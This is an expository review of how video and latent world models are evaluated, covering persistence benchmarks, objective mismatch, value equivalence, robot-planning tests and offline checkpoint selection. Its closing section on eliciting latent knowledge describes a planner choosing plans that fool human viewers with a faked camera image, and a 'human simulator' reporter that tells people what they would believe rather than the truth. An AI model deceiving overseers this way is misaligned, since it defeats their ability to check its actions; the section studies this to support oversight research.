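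Changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, were harder than changes of location. Adding an in-place change to an event lowered the returned-state score by 0.068 on average, while adding a change of location raised it by 0.038. Lu and colleagues suggest that a new location gives the model something to track against the fixed background.

In the Wan-Fun 2.1 family, the returned-state score fell from 0.66 for the model with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 for the one with 14 billion. Wan's developers reported that the underlying models' total score on VBench, a suite of video-quality measures, rose from 83.96% to 86.22% over the same increase in size, so the two criteria would select different models.

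However, the drop is weak evidence that increasing model size harms persistence. The larger model brought the object back in more videos (18.2% against 13.8%), so the two scores come from different sets of clips. If each model made 500 videos, as the counts for LingBot-World imply, those sets contain only 91 and 69 clips. A newer pair of Wan-Fun models showed a smaller drop, from 0.664 to 0.649. It is safer to conclude that the extra parameters brought no visible gain in persistence.

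### Models with memory or stored geometry

Models with explicit memory or 3D state have not done better so far at keeping track of what is out of view. HyDRA, which has a memory for retrieving objects that reappear, had the lowest returned-state score of all 23 models, at 0.445. Spatia, which stores a point cloud, scored 0.586, and VerseCrafter, which uses a 4D geometric record, scored 0.584. Both Wan-Fun 2.1 models scored higher without explicit memory or 3D state. Ma and colleagues also examined a memory-based model, VMem, by eye. After the camera turned back, VMem reproduced the first frame quite accurately, but the process in the scene had not advanced while out of view.

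A memory that stores the glass at 3 centimetres will return it at 3 centimetres, so to get 7 the model must also update the stored state while the glass is out of view. GEN3C's scores fit this explanation, because its 3D record helped much less with in-place changes (0.559) than with changes of location (0.711).

LiveWorld has a separate component that advances events while they are out of sight. According to Lu and colleagues, when LiveWorld's developers removed this component, the foreground deteriorated but the background stayed intact. The component therefore does something that stored geometry does not, though the complete model still scored only 0.600 on WRBench.

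These models differ in training data and base networks as well as memory, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of memory. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data, because developers often teach camera control with rendered videos of static scenes. A model could learn from these videos that the world stands still whenever the camera turns.

### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

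The two persistence tests rely on a model to judge each video. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) instead compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. Some involve hidden objects, but most test visible events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The model being tested receives the first three seconds of a recording, or only the last frame of that clip, and predicts the next five seconds.

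Three of the four scores compare where motion occurs, where and when it occurs, and how much occurs at each place. The fourth is mean squared error. The first score divides the number of pixels that move in both videos by the number that move in either. If 100 pixels move in the real video, 80 in the generated one and 60 in both, the score is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The researchers scaled the combined result so that a second take of the same experiment would get 100.

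In January 2025, the best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 and the original Sora scored 10.0. These models are now old, and later work has revised the benchmark. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the physical effect under test in 59 videos. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but only the brush rotated.

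Rädsch and colleagues corrected these faults, adapted the prompts to each model and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. They then tested six newer models on both the original and revised versions. Four of the fifteen possible pairs of models changed order, giving a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.46. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Faults in the test could therefore change which model someone would choose. They also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so the models can change too.

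### Realistic falls with the wrong gravity

Researchers can also check a generated video against a physical constant. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed objects falling in front of a checkerboard so that they could convert pixels to metres. They gave each model the start of a video, tracked the object in the generated continuation and fitted a quadratic curve to its position over time to calculate its acceleration. On the complete real videos, this method gave 9.78 metres per second squared for free fall, close to the true 9.81.

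The generated objects mostly followed realistic paths but accelerated at the wrong rate. NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5, for example, produced an average acceleration of 4.8 m/s² when continuing real videos of free fall. At that rate, a one-metre drop takes 0.65 seconds instead of 0.45, a difference a viewer could easily miss. The table gives the averages for the Cosmos models on real and simulated videos.

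| Model | Real videos (m/s²) | Simulated videos (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 1, autoregressive | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Cosmos 1, diffusion | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Cosmos 2, 2 billion parameters | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Cosmos 2, 14 billion parameters | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

For gravity, these averages do not support Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that models do about equally well on real and simulated scenes. The Cosmos 2 models are the best of the five on real videos and the worst on simulated ones. The accelerations also varied widely from one video to the next, so a model with a good average can still get many individual falls wrong.

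WorldBench also tests persistence, with scenes such as a ball rolling behind columns. It scores the overlap between the object's outline in the generated video and in the reference. Cosmos 2.5 scored 0.74 on the column scene and 0.10 on a scene with a block and another object. Because the score covers the whole video, it combines errors made while the object was hidden with errors made while it was visible.

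### Mass and friction after a curtain

A model may also need to remember a property that no single frame shows. *Physion++* (2023) tests this with simulated videos in which a curtain interrupts the motion. The events before the interruption reveal a property such as mass or friction, which the model needs in order to predict whether two objects will touch afterwards. If a block slows quickly before the interruption, it may stop short of its target later. This test measures whether the model's answer depends on the property, which a probe does not measure.

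None of the original models reliably used the properties they could have inferred, and the video models performed worse than people on all four properties tested. Models that received the true properties and worked with 3D particles did better than models that worked from 2D images.

More recent systems have not improved much on this. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, tested several on 384 yes-or-no trials from Physion++. Random guessing got 49.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 58.1%. Their own system, which reconstructs the scene in 3D, estimates its physical properties and runs the motion forward, got 59.6%. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is six trials, too few to show that the reconstruction helped.

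The reconstruction was much more useful for questions about what would have happened if an object had been absent. On CLEVRER, a set of simulated collision videos, PhysMind answered 70.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.5. But on CLEVRER questions about what happens next, GPT-5.5 scored 85.7% and PhysMind 67.0%, so an explicit 3D state does not guarantee better forecasts. These systems answer questions rather than generate video, so the results provide little evidence about persistence in video generators.

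### Visual realism and physical correctness

Motamed and colleagues describe a video in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. When Runway Gen 3 continues the video, a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Each frame looks realistic, but the sequence is impossible.

To measure realism, the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. Sora's videos were the hardest to detect, at 55.6% accuracy (chance is 50%). Across eight models, realism had a correlation of −0.46 with the Physics-IQ score (p = 0.249). The researchers conclude that the two are unrelated, but with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, which is consistent with a strong negative relation or a modest positive one. Sora also has a large influence on the result because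 it looked the most realistic and scored the lowest. Its low score was partly due to its frequent cuts to another shot.

Upadhyay and colleagues had fifty people rate generated videos and found that the ratings correlated strongly with the overlap of object outlines. The correlations were 0.77 for realism, 0.85 for quality of motion, 0.66 for consistency and 0.71 for overall quality. The scenes were simple, so an object that went to the wrong place was easy to notice, and people probably gave the video a lower rating for realism as well as for motion. The researchers did not compare the ratings with the measured gravity, where errors are harder to see.

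On WRBench, the correlations between scores for visible events and scores for returned objects were 0.60 to 0.79 across the 23 models. A correlation of 0.79 would be somewhat useful for choosing a model, though Lu and colleagues treat the link as weak. The correlations may also understate the true relation, because several models' returned-object scores come from very few clips. Visible quality can therefore help rule out poor models, but it would not have revealed that the good ones stop processes that are out of view.

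### What a correct ending shows

Automated judges make mistakes, and these matter most when few videos are correct. On StEvo-Bench, the judge's balanced accuracy for progress was 0.64 against human answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose 20 of 100 videos show real progress, and a judge accepts 40% of those and 10% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, but it accepts 8 good videos and 8 bad ones, so half of the apparent successes are false. People agreed with one another no better, at 0.62, so replacing the judge with a single human annotator would not solve the problem.

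Comparing a video with a recording avoids the need for a judge but can penalise other plausible outcomes. Two real takes of the same Physics-IQ experiment had an average overlap of only 0.68 for the location of motion, and 0.54 when timing also counted. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests levers less strictly, checking only whether the lever ends in the position that the balance of torques implies. StEvo-Bench's progress check is looser still because it accepts any change in the right direction, so a glass that should have filled to 7 centimetres would pass at 4.

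A model can also produce a correct ending without a stored state. Given the prompt "a cat jumps onto the bed", a generator can draw the cat on the bed whether or not it kept track of the jump. A test that returns the camera after different intervals would be harder to pass from the prompt alone, since the prompt does not give the water level after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. A model could still calculate each level from the earlier frames when the camera returns, without having updated anything in between. For a short gap, this would work as well as updating the state continuously. It fails once the earlier frames drop out of the model's context, as happened with AETHER, a camera-controlled model that receives only 41 frames and had lost the object by the time the camera turned back.

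## Judging a world model by the decisions it supports

A robot filling a glass may not need a model that tracks the water while the camera faces elsewhere, because the robot can look back before it stops pouring. This suggests a different criterion, which is to prefer the model that leads to better choices of action. Under this criterion, a model needs to represent only what affects those choices.

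This criterion can reverse a ranking based on counting correct properties. Suppose a box has ten hidden properties, including its mass and surface stiffness. Model G has nine of them right but puts the mass at 0.5 kilograms instead of 3. Model H has only the mass right, and puts the stiffness at 250 newtons per metre instead of 1,000. The robot has two tasks. It must shove the resting box so that the box moves off at 1 metre per second, which takes an impulse equal to the mass times the speed. It must also hold the box against a wall with a force of 5 newtons by pressing its finger in to a depth equal to the force divided by the stiffness.

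| | Shoving | Pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 3 newton-seconds | 5 millimetres |
| Action chosen with model G | 0.5 newton-seconds | 5 millimetres |
| Result | 0.17 m/s instead of 1 | 5 newtons |
| Action chosen with model H | 3 newton-seconds | 20 millimetres |
| Result | 1 m/s | 20 newtons instead of 5 |

Model G does better on nine properties and model H on only one, but model H is the better choice for a robot that only shoves boxes. If the robot also has to press boxes, it may crush one when using model H, so the choice depends on how often the robot does each task and how serious each failure would be.

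Judging by results avoids Miller's problem of language dependence, because the box leaves at 0.17 metres per second whether we describe its motion by velocity or by momentum. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of the models, just as a different list of properties can.

### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model and uses it to choose or practise actions. Researchers usually train the model to predict accurately, and train the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out that these objectives differ, and that a model with a higher likelihood does not necessarily give better control, a problem they call objective mismatch.

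A model can make badly wrong predictions and still support good decisions. Suppose a pole's lean z grows by 20% per step without correction, so the next lean is z′ = 1.2z + a, where a is a cart's correction. A robot using the model z′ = cz + a chooses a = −cz, which would bring the pole upright in one step if the model were right. The real result is z′ = (1.2 − c)z, so the lean shrinks whenever c is between 0.2 and 2.2. With c = 0.5, the model wrongly predicts that a leaning pole rights itself without correction, but the robot still balances the pole.

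Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, use a standard cart and pole to show that an inaccurate model can still support good control decisions. They choose the model's coefficients at random, calculate the feedback that would stabilise the system the model describes, and apply that feedback to the real system. The feedback stabilises the real system for a wide variety of models, including ones that are wrong about the length of the pole and the mass of the cart.

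The researchers also tried a harder task, in which the cart must first swing the pole up. The agent saw the real scene only at some steps and otherwise received its own model's output. The model and the policy were trained together only to earn reward. Agents still solved the task when they saw only a tenth of the frames. Some of the resulting models were good enough to train a new policy that could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. For training new policies, these models could outperform a model of the same size trained to predict, but not one ten times as wide. Training for reward therefore helped most when the model was too small to learn everything.

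Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) treats this mismatch as often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes. A model fitted closely to one task can then be wrong in the situations that have become important.

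### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model needs to get right. A value function v assigns a number to each state, such as the total reward an agent can expect from there. Given a policy π, a model with rewards r and transition probabilities p turns v into a new function, called the Bellman update:

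(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

The Bellman update for a policy π and a function v is the reward expected from the next action plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same Bellman update for every π in Π and every v in V, even if their other predictions differ.

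Adding a policy or function to these sets creates another condition that an acceptable model must meet. Suppose a shoved box stops short of a target with probability 0.2, stops on it with probability 0.5 and falls off the table with probability 0.3. If the robot never shoves boxes, a model can assign these outcomes any probabilities. If it does shove them, and the only function in V gives 1 for hitting the target and 0 otherwise, the model must give the target a probability of 0.5, but it can still predict that the box never falls. Adding a function that gives −1 for a fall means the model must also give falling a probability of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for stopping short.

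As the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of acceptable models can only shrink. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when the sets include all policies and functions, only the true transition law remains. An engineer with a narrow set of tasks can therefore use a smaller model than someone who wants one model for every purpose. Grimm and colleagues see this as the main practical benefit, because a smaller model can save computation and memory without reducing performance.

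The limit depends on V containing every function of the state. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues restrict V to the long-run values of the policies themselves, which the update leaves unchanged (T_π v = v). The model can then be wrong about facts that never affect reward, even if Π contains every policy. For example, if the robot earns reward only for moving boxes, the model can be wrong about how their paint fades.

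### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

MuZero, a reinforcement-learning program that reached state-of-the-art performance in chess, Go and Atari games, learns a model of roughly this kind. It converts the current observation into a latent state, then steps that state forward through a sequence of recorded actions. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes its loss over K steps as

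loss = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ CE(π̂ₖ, πₖ) + CE(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + CE(r̂ₖ, rₖ) ]

where CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target, and the three terms cover the policy, the value and the reward. The value targets come partly from a search through possible future moves. No term compares the latent state with the next board or screen, so training does not directly reward MuZero for predicting what the game will look like.

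Jinke He and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's learned model could evaluate policies it was not trained on. The model generalised poorly to these policies, which limits how much the agent can improve by planning, because planning involves considering behaviour that differs from the current policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions that are already likely under the current policy, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

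We would expect something like this from the definition of value equivalence, which sets no conditions for policies outside Π. A model can support excellent play by its own agent and still be a poor guide to what a different agent should do. Someone who plans to reuse a world model with new policies should therefore test it with policies unlike those that produced its training data.

### Video quality and usefulness to robots

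Researchers who build video models for robots have run into objective mismatch again. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on recordings of a simulated two-armed robot and averaged 16 measures, such as sharpness, smoothness of motion and depth accuracy, into one video score. This score correlated at 0.825 with human judgements of the videos, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for producing training data, and 0.360 with their usefulness for planning.

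For the data test, the researchers used each model to generate 25 examples of a task and trained a robot policy on them. For the planning test, they converted the model's predicted video features into actions and executed them in a simulator. The table shows average success rates on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. A policy trained on real data succeeded 71.5% of the time.

| Model | Policy trained on generated data | Planning with the model |
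|---|---|---|
| WoW | 58.0% | 20.5% |
| RoboMaster | 37.5% | 14.0% |
| Vidar | 33.0% | 10.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| TesserAct | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 14.0% | 15.0% |

WoW is the best choice for both data and planning, but RoboMaster is second for data and fifth for planning, so a single ranking can't capture usefulness either. TesserAct's results are identical in the two tests on both tasks, which may be a copying error.

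Only these six models have scores on the two tests, so the lower correlations are uncertain. With six models, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.91. The results are consistent with video quality being a poor guide to planning, but also with a fairly strong relation between video quality and planning performance.

Shang and colleagues also used two of the models to evaluate policies. They ran five policies of varying skill inside each model and compared the success rates with those in the simulator. The ranking from CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, agreed closely with the simulator's, while the ranking from Cosmos-Predict 2.5 agreed less well. Both models overestimated the success rates. This does little harm when choosing between policies, but it could lead someone to deploy one that isn't ready. An extended version, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), adds touch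 sensing, real robots and tests in which policies train inside the world model.

*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) checks whether a robot could carry out the behaviour in a predicted video. If the video shows a human hand, software estimates the hand's position in three dimensions and maps it to the robot's gripper. If it shows a robot arm, an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from changes between frames, predicts the joint movements. The robot then executes the actions in a simulated copy of the scene, and the benchmark checks each step of the task as well as the final result. Errors in converting the video to actions can also cause a failure, so a low score does not prove that the video showed an impossible action.

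In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes several plans, uses a world model to generate a video of each, scores the videos and acts on the best plan, then repeats the process. World models improved the agent's results on all four types of task tested. With the video generator Runway Gen4, for example, accuracy at identifying partly hidden objects rose from 50.3% to 64.8%, and the agent needed fewer steps. How well a model followed the requested actions mattered more than visual quality, which did not reliably predict which model helped most. Training an existing generator on more data with recorded actions improved results more than switching to a better generator did.

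### Choosing a latent space for robots

These benchmarks compare models that differ in many ways at once. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, changed only the encoder and the components that depend on it. They trained a world model on each encoder's latent space, using the same recordings of a real robot. Three of the encoders had learned to preserve pixels, and three had learned more abstract features of images or video, such as the layout of objects.

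They then ran a robot policy, OpenVLA, inside each world model, and two vision-language models judged from the generated video whether the policy completed its task. In a second test, they took a real four-step movement and searched for the actions whose predicted result best matched it. The table shows how often the policy succeeded and how far the recovered actions were from the real ones.

| Encoder | Learned to preserve | Policy success | Action error |
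|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Pixels | 16.9% | 0.612 |
| VA-VAE | Pixels | 17.5% | 0.543 |
| Cosmos | Pixels | 24.4% | 0.661 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Abstract features | 34.4% | 0.424 |
| Web-DINO | Abstract features | 21.2% | 0.474 |
| SigLIP 2 | Abstract features | 32.5% | 0.523 |

The encoders that preserve pixels were still better on low-level image quality, so choosing by pixel scores would favour them. But Nilaksh and colleagues conclude that abstract features are the better foundation for robot world models.

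The action errors support this conclusion better than the policy success rates do. The policy acted only inside the world model, so a high success rate could mean that the model predicts contact accurately or that it makes every grasp succeed. The optimistic models in *WorldArena* show that the second possibility is a real risk. The action test compares the recovered actions with ones a robot actually took. Compressing the V-JEPA 2.1 features improved policy success slightly, to 36.2%, but worsened the action error to 0.548, slightly above VA-VAE's. With a larger world model, the encoders that preserve pixels partly caught up on policy success but still lagged on action recovery.

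### Matching the evidence to the use

Yu and colleagues rank kinds of evaluation from L0, visual plausibility, to L7, usefulness for improving policies. They call this a hierarchy of evidence rather than a single scale because the levels differ in several respects at once. They argue that video-model researchers have run into objective mismatch again without adopting the methods that reinforcement-learning researchers developed for it. They propose a "decision contract" that states the policies, values and outcomes a model must get right. This applies value equivalence to evaluation, since a model's accuracy is defined only relative to a specified set of policies Π and value functions V.

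Evidence from the lower levels can mislead when a planner searches for the plan that the model scores highest. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each earn 10 points in reality, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimates will average about 10, but the highest will typically be about 13.2, so the planner will choose a plan that the model overrates by about 3.2 points. Reducing the average error does not solve this if a few large errors remain. Yu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how far a planner can exploit a model's mistakes, which recent papers rarely do.

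### Faithful latent states and control

If good decisions require an accurate model, a successful agent should have one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether this is so. Let f be the true transition law, f̂ the learned one, and r the map from the true state s to the model's latent state. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions:

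f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

r(s₁) ≠ r(s₂) whenever s₁ ≠ s₂

The first condition means that predicting in the latent space gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. The second means that different true states have different latent states. A collapsed encoder, which maps everything to zero, would meet only the first. Faithfulness requires much more than value equivalence because it applies to the whole state, whatever the task.

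To test the first condition, the researchers measure latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of an episode, roll the model forward through H recorded actions without further observations, and compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the real observations:

LRC(H) = R²(encoded state after H steps, predicted state after H steps)

A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. For the second condition, they use probes to recover positions and velocities.

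They tested three designs. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct observations and predict rewards, and TD-MPC2 learns to predict latent states, rewards and values without reconstruction. LeWM is a JEPA, which learns without rewards and relies on a planner added afterwards. The tasks were a pendulum, a cart that has to swing up a pole, and a two-joint arm. The researchers trained every design both on images and on the true simulator state. Some results on the cart and pole were:

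| Model | Input | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | One image and true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned nearly as much reward from images as from the true state, although its 30-step predictions were almost useless. LeWM earned much less than TD-MPC2, even though its predictions were much better. Without the added velocity, the 10-step consistency was 63.8% for DreamerV3, 29.6% for TD-MPC2 and 96.7% for LeWM. Choosing the model with the highest consistency would therefore have selected LeWM, which had the worst control, with a reward of only 151.

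The reward depends on the planner or policy as well as the world model, so this comparison does not isolate the model's contribution. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also learn policies and value estimates, which may contain knowledge missing from their rollouts, and they receive a new observation at every step. LeWM's planner uses only the rollouts, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps. The researchers also measured consistency on episodes with random actions. These differ from the behaviour DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 mostly learn from, so unfamiliar situations may explain part of their low scores.

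When the planner stays the same, faithfulness matters more. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true simulator and added noise to its transitions. Reward fell along with consistency, while probes still recovered the state perfectly. But when they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, reward could stay high even as consistency collapsed. In another test, they passed the true state through invertible nonlinear layers before giving it to LeWM. Consistency and reward both fell with more layers, and LeWM solved the task only when there was one layer or none.

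Probes recovered positions with 0–7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and velocities with 3–22%. Adding the true velocity raised TD-MPC2's 10-step consistency from 29.6% to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward, and it did not help DreamerV3. In these experiments, a better estimate of a hidden property did not guarantee better control.

The researchers conclude that their results are counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They go further in their summary, stating that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This is too strong for LeWM with the true state as input, which had an LRC of 99.9% and earned a high reward.

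### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that performs nearly optimally on a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment approximately. The reconstruction requires only the agent's responses to different goals, not access to its internal states.

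We can infer a probability from an agent's choice between goals. Suppose a certain shove tips a box 30% of the time, and an agent will shove the box ten times. We ask the agent to bet on whether the box will tip at most three times or more than three times. "At most three" wins about 65% of the time, so a good agent chooses it. If we lower the dividing line to two, "at most two" wins only 38% of the time, so the agent bets on "more than two" instead. The point where it switches shows that the probability of tipping is about 0.3.

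The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and can observe the whole environment. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions and proves the result for less general agents.

The theorem does not conflict with the experiments on DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Those agents learned one task at a time, so they were not general in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem also concerns information anywhere in the agent, such as in its policy or value estimates. Latent rollout consistency tests only the component that the agent's designers call the world model, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still produce poor latent rollouts.

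The theorem gives a reason to test many different goals when choosing a model. Near-optimal success at a wide range of goals is strong evidence that the agent has an accurate model of its environment, while success at one goal is only weak evidence. Value equivalence leads to a similar result, since fewer models are acceptable when a model must give correct results for a larger set of policies and value functions.

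### Predicting when control will fail

Testing a model by acting with it takes time and can be dangerous on a physical robot. Researchers want an offline measure, calculated from the model and existing recordings, that predicts how well control will work. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked for one in LunarLander, a simple game in which a player fires engines to land a spacecraft.

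They trained world models on 872 episodes played by people, saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every five epochs (passes through the data), and used each checkpoint to plan landings. In one training run, the smoothed average return rose to 153.0 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the loss on held-out recordings kept improving. Selecting the checkpoint with the best fit would therefore have yielded one that could no longer plan a successful landing.

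In the first version of the work, from July 2026, Smolyanskiy compared 40 measures with the planning results and reported that the reward observability fraction (ROF) predicted performance best. ROF is the share of the reward prediction's sensitivity that lies in latent directions affecting the next 25 predicted observations. He combined it with three other measures into a score for choosing checkpoints. He also reported that a policy trained inside the selected model beat one trained in the real game by about 24.5 points, with about 65 times fewer real interactions.

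The later version, by Smolyanskiy and Shock, withdraws the claims that ROF and the combined score can predict performance and select checkpoints. The original result came from a single training run, in which the correlation between ROF and return was −0.71. In other runs, it ranged from −0.55 to +0.79. Even the same random seed and settings led to a collapse on one type of graphics processor but not on another.

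ROF also depends on the units of the latent state. Suppose only the first of two latent components affects observations, and the reward depends equally on both. ROF is then 1/2. Changing the first component's units so that its values triple reduces ROF to 1/10 without changing any prediction.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then widened the search to 27 measures, including prediction errors and properties of the latent dynamics. They summarised each over training in four ways, such as its average and its trend, and compared the resulting 108 candidates with the outcomes of 17 training runs. The strongest correlation was 0.82 in absolute value, which would look impressive if reported alone.

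A search this wide will find strong correlations by chance. At the 5% level, about five of 108 useless measures would be expected to pass, and if the measures were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.6%. These measures were related to one another, so the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the outcomes among the runs, recalculated all 108 correlations and kept the largest, then repeated this many times. A measure passed only if its actual correlation was stronger than the largest shuffled correlation usually was. The thresholds were between 0.755 and 0.882, and none of the 108 measures passed.

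The best candidate was the trend in prediction error for total reward. On twelve new runs, its correlations with the two measures of control were only −0.17 and −0.09. The prediction error fell in ten of the twelve runs, including some where control collapsed.

Checkpoint selection also explains the reported advantage of the policy trained in the world model over the one trained in the real game. Each policy was the best of 20 checkpoints on the same 100 test episodes, where the world-model policy scored 217.5 and the real-game policy scored 193.0. On 100 new episodes, they scored 189.5 and 183.7, a difference well within the noise. The world-model policy still needed far fewer real interactions, as originally claimed.

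The negative result comes from only 17 runs, all using one game and one kind of world model. With so few runs, a candidate needed a very strong correlation to pass, so the search could have missed a moderately useful one. But there is a plausible reason for the failure, since offline measures test the model on situations that people reached, while a planner's own actions can lead elsewhere over hundreds of steps. The models also predicted rare events badly. For a recorded crash 25 steps ahead, they predicted a reward of −7 to −10 instead of −100.

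The findings for *VIScore*, an offline score for latent world models, are much more hopeful. It takes about seven seconds per checkpoint, and in its developers' pooled results it has a correlation of 0.90 with planning success. Pooling can produce a high correlation if the score mainly separates easy settings from hard ones, in which case it might not identify the best checkpoint within a single run. Other researchers could check this by testing the score on new training runs.

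Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend spending a small budget on trials with the planner itself, but these need enough episodes to be informative. In LunarLander, returns had a standard deviation of about 80 to 120 points between episodes, so an average over 20 episodes has a standard error of roughly 18 to 27 points. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 256 to 576 episodes per checkpoint, which is easy in a simulated game but difficult on a physical robot.

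## Choosing a model when nobody can check the hidden facts

Trials with a planner can show which world model leads to better results, but only if someone can observe the results. Scoring hidden properties similarly requires knowing their true values. Researchers could tell that a probe had recovered a box's mass only because the simulator stored the true mass. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case where nobody has the right answers and the camera may show something false.

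### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A world model receives the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human viewer. Many of these sequences are too complicated for the viewer to follow. Two of them might both lead to a predicted video of a diamond in the vault, even though one stops a robber and the other lets the robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

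The model's latent state may still distinguish the two cases. The model probably has to represent the picture in front of the lens in order to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the robber reaches it. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the latent state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A reporter is in effect a probe that answers in words, but nobody can label the cases where its answers matter most.

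### Two reporters that agree in training

If we train the reporter by the obvious method, on cases that people understand and can label, two quite different reporters would get every case right.

The direct translator converts the model's state into human terms. If the model represents what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions.

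| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber leaves with the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| The robber holds up a crude photograph | Obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| The robber installs a perfect fake image | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

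The training set includes only cases where people can tell what happened, so their conclusions always match the truth. Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, and adding more such cases would not separate them. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes while the direct translator is penalized for correct answers.

### More sensors and better labels

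Adding a touch sensor solved the problem of contact stiffness, which a camera could not detect. In the vault, however, the planner searches for plans that produce the right readings on whatever sensors are installed. Suppose there are ten sensors, and each independently misses a theft with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten miss a random theft is one in ten billion, but among a trillion different theft plans, about a hundred would escape them all. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but object to relying on them, because the method may fail against sufficiently complex plans and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

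Better labels might also help. One person could operate the vault and try to mislead an observer, then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits one, while the observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong, but one that checks all hundred, as a very thorough person would, gets it right. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

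AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a network might learn useful regularities with less computation than it takes to explain them to people. The best predictive model might also lack concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted that model could predict the video well without knowing how to label it.
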